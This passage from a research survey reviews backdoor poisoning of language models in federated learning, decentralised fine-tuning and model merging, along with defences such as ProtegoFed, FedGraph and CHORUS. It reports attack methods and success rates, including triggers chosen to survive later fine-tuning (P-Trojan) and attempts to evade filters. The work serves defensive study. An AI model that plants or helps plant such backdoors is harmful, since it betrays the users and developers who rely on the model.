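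Lelle also compared two ways of detecting poisoned adapters. A statistic calculated from the weights separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a larger model from the same family, it ranked a poisoned adapter above a clean one only 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A behavioural test, which measures the model's responses to a set of probe phrases, worked on both models without adjustment. It was less reliable when the probes shared no words with the trigger, and one of its two measures failed completely on a trigger made of common words.

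### Poison spread over honest clients

A federated language model can acquire a backdoor even if every client is honest. Clients may train on users' conversations, crowd workers' answers or public datasets, and an attacker can put poisoned examples into any of these. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this on two question-answering datasets, with ten clients and two models of 7 billion weights each. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string of letters. The table shows how the attack success rate depended on where the poisoned examples were:

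| Clients with poisoned data | Poisoned share of their data | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | over 60% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | over 70% |
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 93 to 99.5% |

By these figures, poisoning 2 percent of each client's data worked at least as well as poisoning twice as many examples held by only four clients. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly as the share of poisoned data grew.

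Zhao and colleagues explain the effect as a signal that builds up when the server averages the updates. They measure it by splitting the combined update into a part that points in the backdoor's direction and a remainder:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the backdoor part)² / (length of the remainder)²

Suppose that each of ten updates has a backdoor part 0.1 units long, in the same direction for all ten, and a remainder 1 unit long in a direction unrelated to the others. For a single update, the ratio of the backdoor part's squared length to the remainder's is 0.01. In the average, the backdoor part is still 0.1 units long, but the remainders partly cancel and shrink to about 0.32 units, so the ratio rises to about 0.1. Averaging would instead dilute a backdoor that came from only one client. The real increase is probably smaller, since honest updates also have some direction in common.

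A server could not use this ratio as a detector, because the researchers had to know which clients were affected to calculate it. They found the backdoor's direction by subtracting the clean clients' average update from the affected clients' average update.

Defences that look for malicious clients rely on most updates being clean. Krum and FreqFed, which analyses the frequencies in each update, kept the attack success rate near zero when fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, but failed above that level. The paper calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is too strong when only a minority of clients is affected. But if every client has some poisoned data, any update Krum chooses will be poisoned.

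The poisoned updates also become harder to recognise as training continues. Once the model has learned the backdoor, the poisoned examples produce little further change, and the affected clients' updates look much like other clients' updates. Inspection may therefore be most effective early in training.

### Cleaning the data

ProtegoFed filters out poisoned examples instead of malicious clients. Before training, each client calculates how every example would change a small part of the adapter. Poisoned examples tend to stand out because they link many different questions to the same answer. The client groups its examples by these changes and sends the server the centre of the largest group. The server combines the centres into one reference point, and each client keeps only the examples that fall into the same group as this point.

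The common reference matters because a client may have too few examples to recognise the poisoned ones on its own, or so many poisoned ones that they form its largest group. When the researchers distributed the poisoned examples very unevenly, clients working alone found only about half of them, but found nearly all of them with the common reference.

In the main tests, 10 percent of the data on each of 25 clients was poisoned. ProtegoFed found between 92 and 100 percent of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations of dataset and poisoning method. In one of these combinations, Krum reduced it only from 98 to 97 percent. When no data was poisoned, ProtegoFed's filtering lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, on one dataset with very unevenly distributed poison, about half of the examples it removed were clean, judging by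 the reported scores.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade the filter by linking one trigger to four different answers. The filter found only 62 percent of the poisoned examples, but the attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time even without a defence. Making the examples less conspicuous also made the backdoor too hard for the model to learn. This was only one attempt at evasion, so other better-hidden attacks might still succeed.

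ProtegoFed stops working if poisoned examples outnumber clean ones on every client. It also depends on clients filtering their data honestly. When 40 percent of the clients were malicious, ProtegoFed alone left an attack success rate of 40 percent, while combining it with FreqFed reduced the rate to zero.

### Updates that agree too much

When several malicious clients take part, the similarity of their updates can reveal them. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that honest clients' updates to a language model point in varied directions, while updates from clients planting the same backdoor agree closely. Its defence builds a network by linking clients whose updates are sufficiently similar, then rejects clients whose position in the network is unusual. FoolsGold used a similar idea for earlier federated models, but FedGraph also considers how each client is connected to the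 rest of the network.

The tests used ten clients, up to four of them malicious. Across five attacks that made the model express negative sentiment, FedGraph caught an average of 95.5 percent of malicious updates and rejected 2.3 percent of honest ones. FLAME caught no more than 31 percent of malicious updates in any of these attacks and rejected about half of the honest ones. FedGraph did less well when clients' data differed greatly, catching only 56 percent of malicious updates in one attack in the most uneven setting.

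Chen and colleagues report that FedGraph consistently lowers attack success rates below 10 percent, but their full results include many exceptions. When the backdoor was meant to make the model misjudge a text's sentiment, the rate stayed between 29 and 50 percent. The rate was about as high without the trigger, so most of these "successes" were probably ordinary mistakes.

The test of general language quality is also hard to trust. It uses perplexity, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between. Plain averaging scored about 256,000, which is larger than the vocabulary of any of the three models in the study. A model that guessed uniformly at random would do better, so the measurement may be wrong.

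FedGraph assumes that most clients are honest, and its signal depends on agreement among several malicious clients, which a lone attacker cannot produce. If poisoned data are spread over all the clients, there is no separate malicious group to find. The server also has to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. ProtegoFed could in principle work alongside secure aggregation, because its server needs each client's reference point but not the client's update.

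### Without a central server

The server can also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) examines a server that plants a backdoor in a federated question-answering model, and finds that the model's answers are nearly indistinguishable in quality from those of clean models. Only the clients could catch such a server, and only by inspecting the shared model.

Decentralised fine-tuning has no server. Each participant, or node, trains its own adapter, exchanges it with a few neighbours, and averages the adapters it receives with its own. Nobody sees all the updates, and an honest node that averages in a backdoored adapter absorbs part of the backdoor and passes it on in the next round.

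Biswas and colleagues tested a backdoor attack in networks of 16 nodes with three neighbours each. The backdoor made the model refuse any request containing the trigger. With one attacker and no defence, the average attack success rate among the attacker's neighbours reached between 48 and 63 percent, depending on the model and dataset. In one set-up, the worst-affected honest node reached 78 percent without training on any poisoned examples. The rate in that set-up stayed near its normal level for about twelve rounds and then climbed steeply, so a test that stopped at round ten would have missed the attack.

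The CHORUS defence has neighbouring nodes test how an adapter behaves. In one test, a node gives the model an example in which a made-up trigger word leads to a refusal, then a different question containing that word. A model with a backdoored adapter is more likely to repeat the refusal than one with a clean adapter, even though the word is not the attacker's trigger. All the nodes that received the adapter share their scores and judge it by majority vote.

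The other test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. Showing a model a sentence normally makes that sentence much more likely in its next answer. If the model has memorised the sentence, it was already likely, so showing it makes little difference. The node calculates

movability ratio = increase for the received adapter / increase for the node's own adapter

The increase is in the average log-probability of the sentence's words. In one example, it was 1.07 for the receiving nodes and −0.08 for the attacker, a ratio of about −0.07. CHORUS rejects an adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. In the researchers' tests, the ratio was at most 0.024 for attackers and at least 0.110 for honest nodes, only 0.01 above the threshold.

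In one set-up, each of the two tests missed 8 to 10 percent of the attacker's adapters when used alone, but together they missed none. In all four set-ups, CHORUS kept the attack's success rate among the attacker's neighbours to at most 2.2 percent and rejected fewer than 5 percent of honest adapters. AlignIns, an existing detector adapted for comparison, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's. A detector with only a handful of updates to compare has little basis for deciding which one is unusual.

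CHORUS makes training three to four times slower. It also requires an honest majority among every node's neighbours, so at most one of three neighbours can be an attacker. It looks specifically for refusals, so a backdoor that adds a malicious link could escape both tests.

Biswas and colleagues recommend stopping a backdoor at the attacker's immediate neighbours, before those neighbours start to relay it. The attacker in the main tests never leaves, so it is unknown how long honest nodes would keep passing a backdoor to one another after the attacker left.

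### Merging finished models

Model merging combines separately trained models without further training. The models usually come from the same original, or base, model. In a simple version, the developer subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model, and adds the differences back together:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Each τ is one model's difference from the base, and λ is a scaling factor. If λ is 1/n, this is the same arithmetic as one round of federated averaging. Model merging is common. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 160 merged models derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone.

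A backdoor in a merged model has to survive dilution only once, during merging. It faces no later rounds unless somebody retrains the model, so the lifespan measure does not apply. Stealth also has a different meaning, because the developer has every finished component and can inspect each one for as long as necessary. A developer who finds a bad component can leave it out and merge the others again without repeating any training.

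In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) studied merging with image models, not language models. They subtracted a clean model's weights from those of a backdoored model trained for the same task, and treated the difference as the backdoor itself. Adding more of this vector to a clean model sharply raised the attack success rate while barely changing ordinary accuracy, and subtracting it weakened the backdoor. In one test, they merged one backdoored model with nine clean ones at λ = 0.1, which reduces the vector to a tenth of its length.

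Merging with clean models can weaken a backdoor, but some backdoors survive well. Pawlak and colleagues attribute this mainly to triggers that exploit weaknesses in the base model. Every component model inherits those weaknesses, so averaging does not remove them. As with the optimised triggers in DOPA and SPA, part of what survives may therefore be an existing weakness rather than a planted behaviour. However, the researchers also got a backdoor with a simple fixed trigger to survive by combining several versions of its vector.

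The defence subtracts the vector of a harmless backdoor made by the defender, for example with a plain white square as the trigger. This reportedly weakens attacks whose triggers the defender doesn't know, because different backdoor vectors point in partly similar directions. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was 0.50 to 0.67, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The lower end of that range is weak evidence of a common structure, because the vectors from one clean model to two others would have a similarity of about 0.5 even if all three models differed from one another only at random.

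For language models, the trigger may be the easiest part of a backdoor to notice. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) notes that two earlier attacks, BadMerging on image models and Merge Hijacking on language models, rely on visible patches or particular words, which defenders can look for in the input. Chen and colleagues show that a component can pass inspection by itself and still produce a backdoored merged model, so developers need to test the merged model as well.

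### Retraining by a later owner

The main tests of poisoned instruction tuning, FedGraph and CHORUS all keep the poisoned data or the attacker in place until training ends, so they show how a backdoor enters a language model built by several parties but not how long it lasts afterwards. Apart from word-prediction tests such as SDBA's on GPT-2, the evidence on persistence comes mostly from models that one party trained.

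Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, consider an attacker who releases a backdoored model and then has no further influence. An unsuspecting user fine-tunes it twice, first on clean examples of the task the attacker targeted, then on new tasks. Their attack, P-Trojan, chooses a trigger for which training on the clean task also tends to strengthen the backdoor, the same gradient alignment that BadCLIP++ relies on. The target task was judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the new tasks were mathematics and programming. The table gives attack success rates in percent for a model with 1.5 billion weights:

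| Attack | At release | After clean examples | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (fixed trigger) | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger optimised only for initial success | 100 | 4 | 17 |
| BadEdit (direct change to the weights) | 53 | 54 | 52 |
| P-Trojan | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The second row shows that a perfect success rate at release is a poor predictor of persistence. BadEdit lasted as well as P-Trojan but was much weaker from the start.

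While training on the new tasks, the user in this test also replayed old data, meaning that the training included some clean film reviews so that the model would not forget how to judge them. The researchers compared this with two alternatives, ordinary fine-tuning without old data and a method that freezes part of the model:

| Fine-tuning on new tasks | Attack success | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
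|---|---|---|---|---|
| No old data | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| With old data | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Part of the model frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

The last three columns give accuracy on ordinary inputs. Replaying the old data preserved much of the skill at judging reviews that the model lost in runs without replay. It also preserved the backdoor, although none of the replayed examples contained the trigger, so a user who replays old data to keep a model's skills may also keep a backdoor. Because the comparison is between separate training runs, the experiment shows that replay prevents a backdoor from weakening, not that it revives one that has already faded.

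The attack left detectable signs despite its success rates. After the same fine-tuning with old data, a model without a backdoor scored 58.9 percent in mathematics, compared with 41 percent for the P-Trojan model. A user with a clean model for comparison could notice that gap, although the two smaller models in the study showed no such loss. An existing detector also recognised 99 percent of triggered inputs, but it raised false alarms on 10 percent of clean ones. If one input in a thousand contained the trigger, there would be about a hundred false alarms for each real detection. As with SPA, the main results do not include the trigger's success rate on a clean model.

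Cui and colleagues did not test P-Trojan with averaging. In federated learning, honest clients often train on examples of the same task in every round, which resembles constant replay and could preserve an aligned backdoor. But, as with BadCLIP++, averaging with other clients' updates could disrupt the alignment before the backdoor is established.
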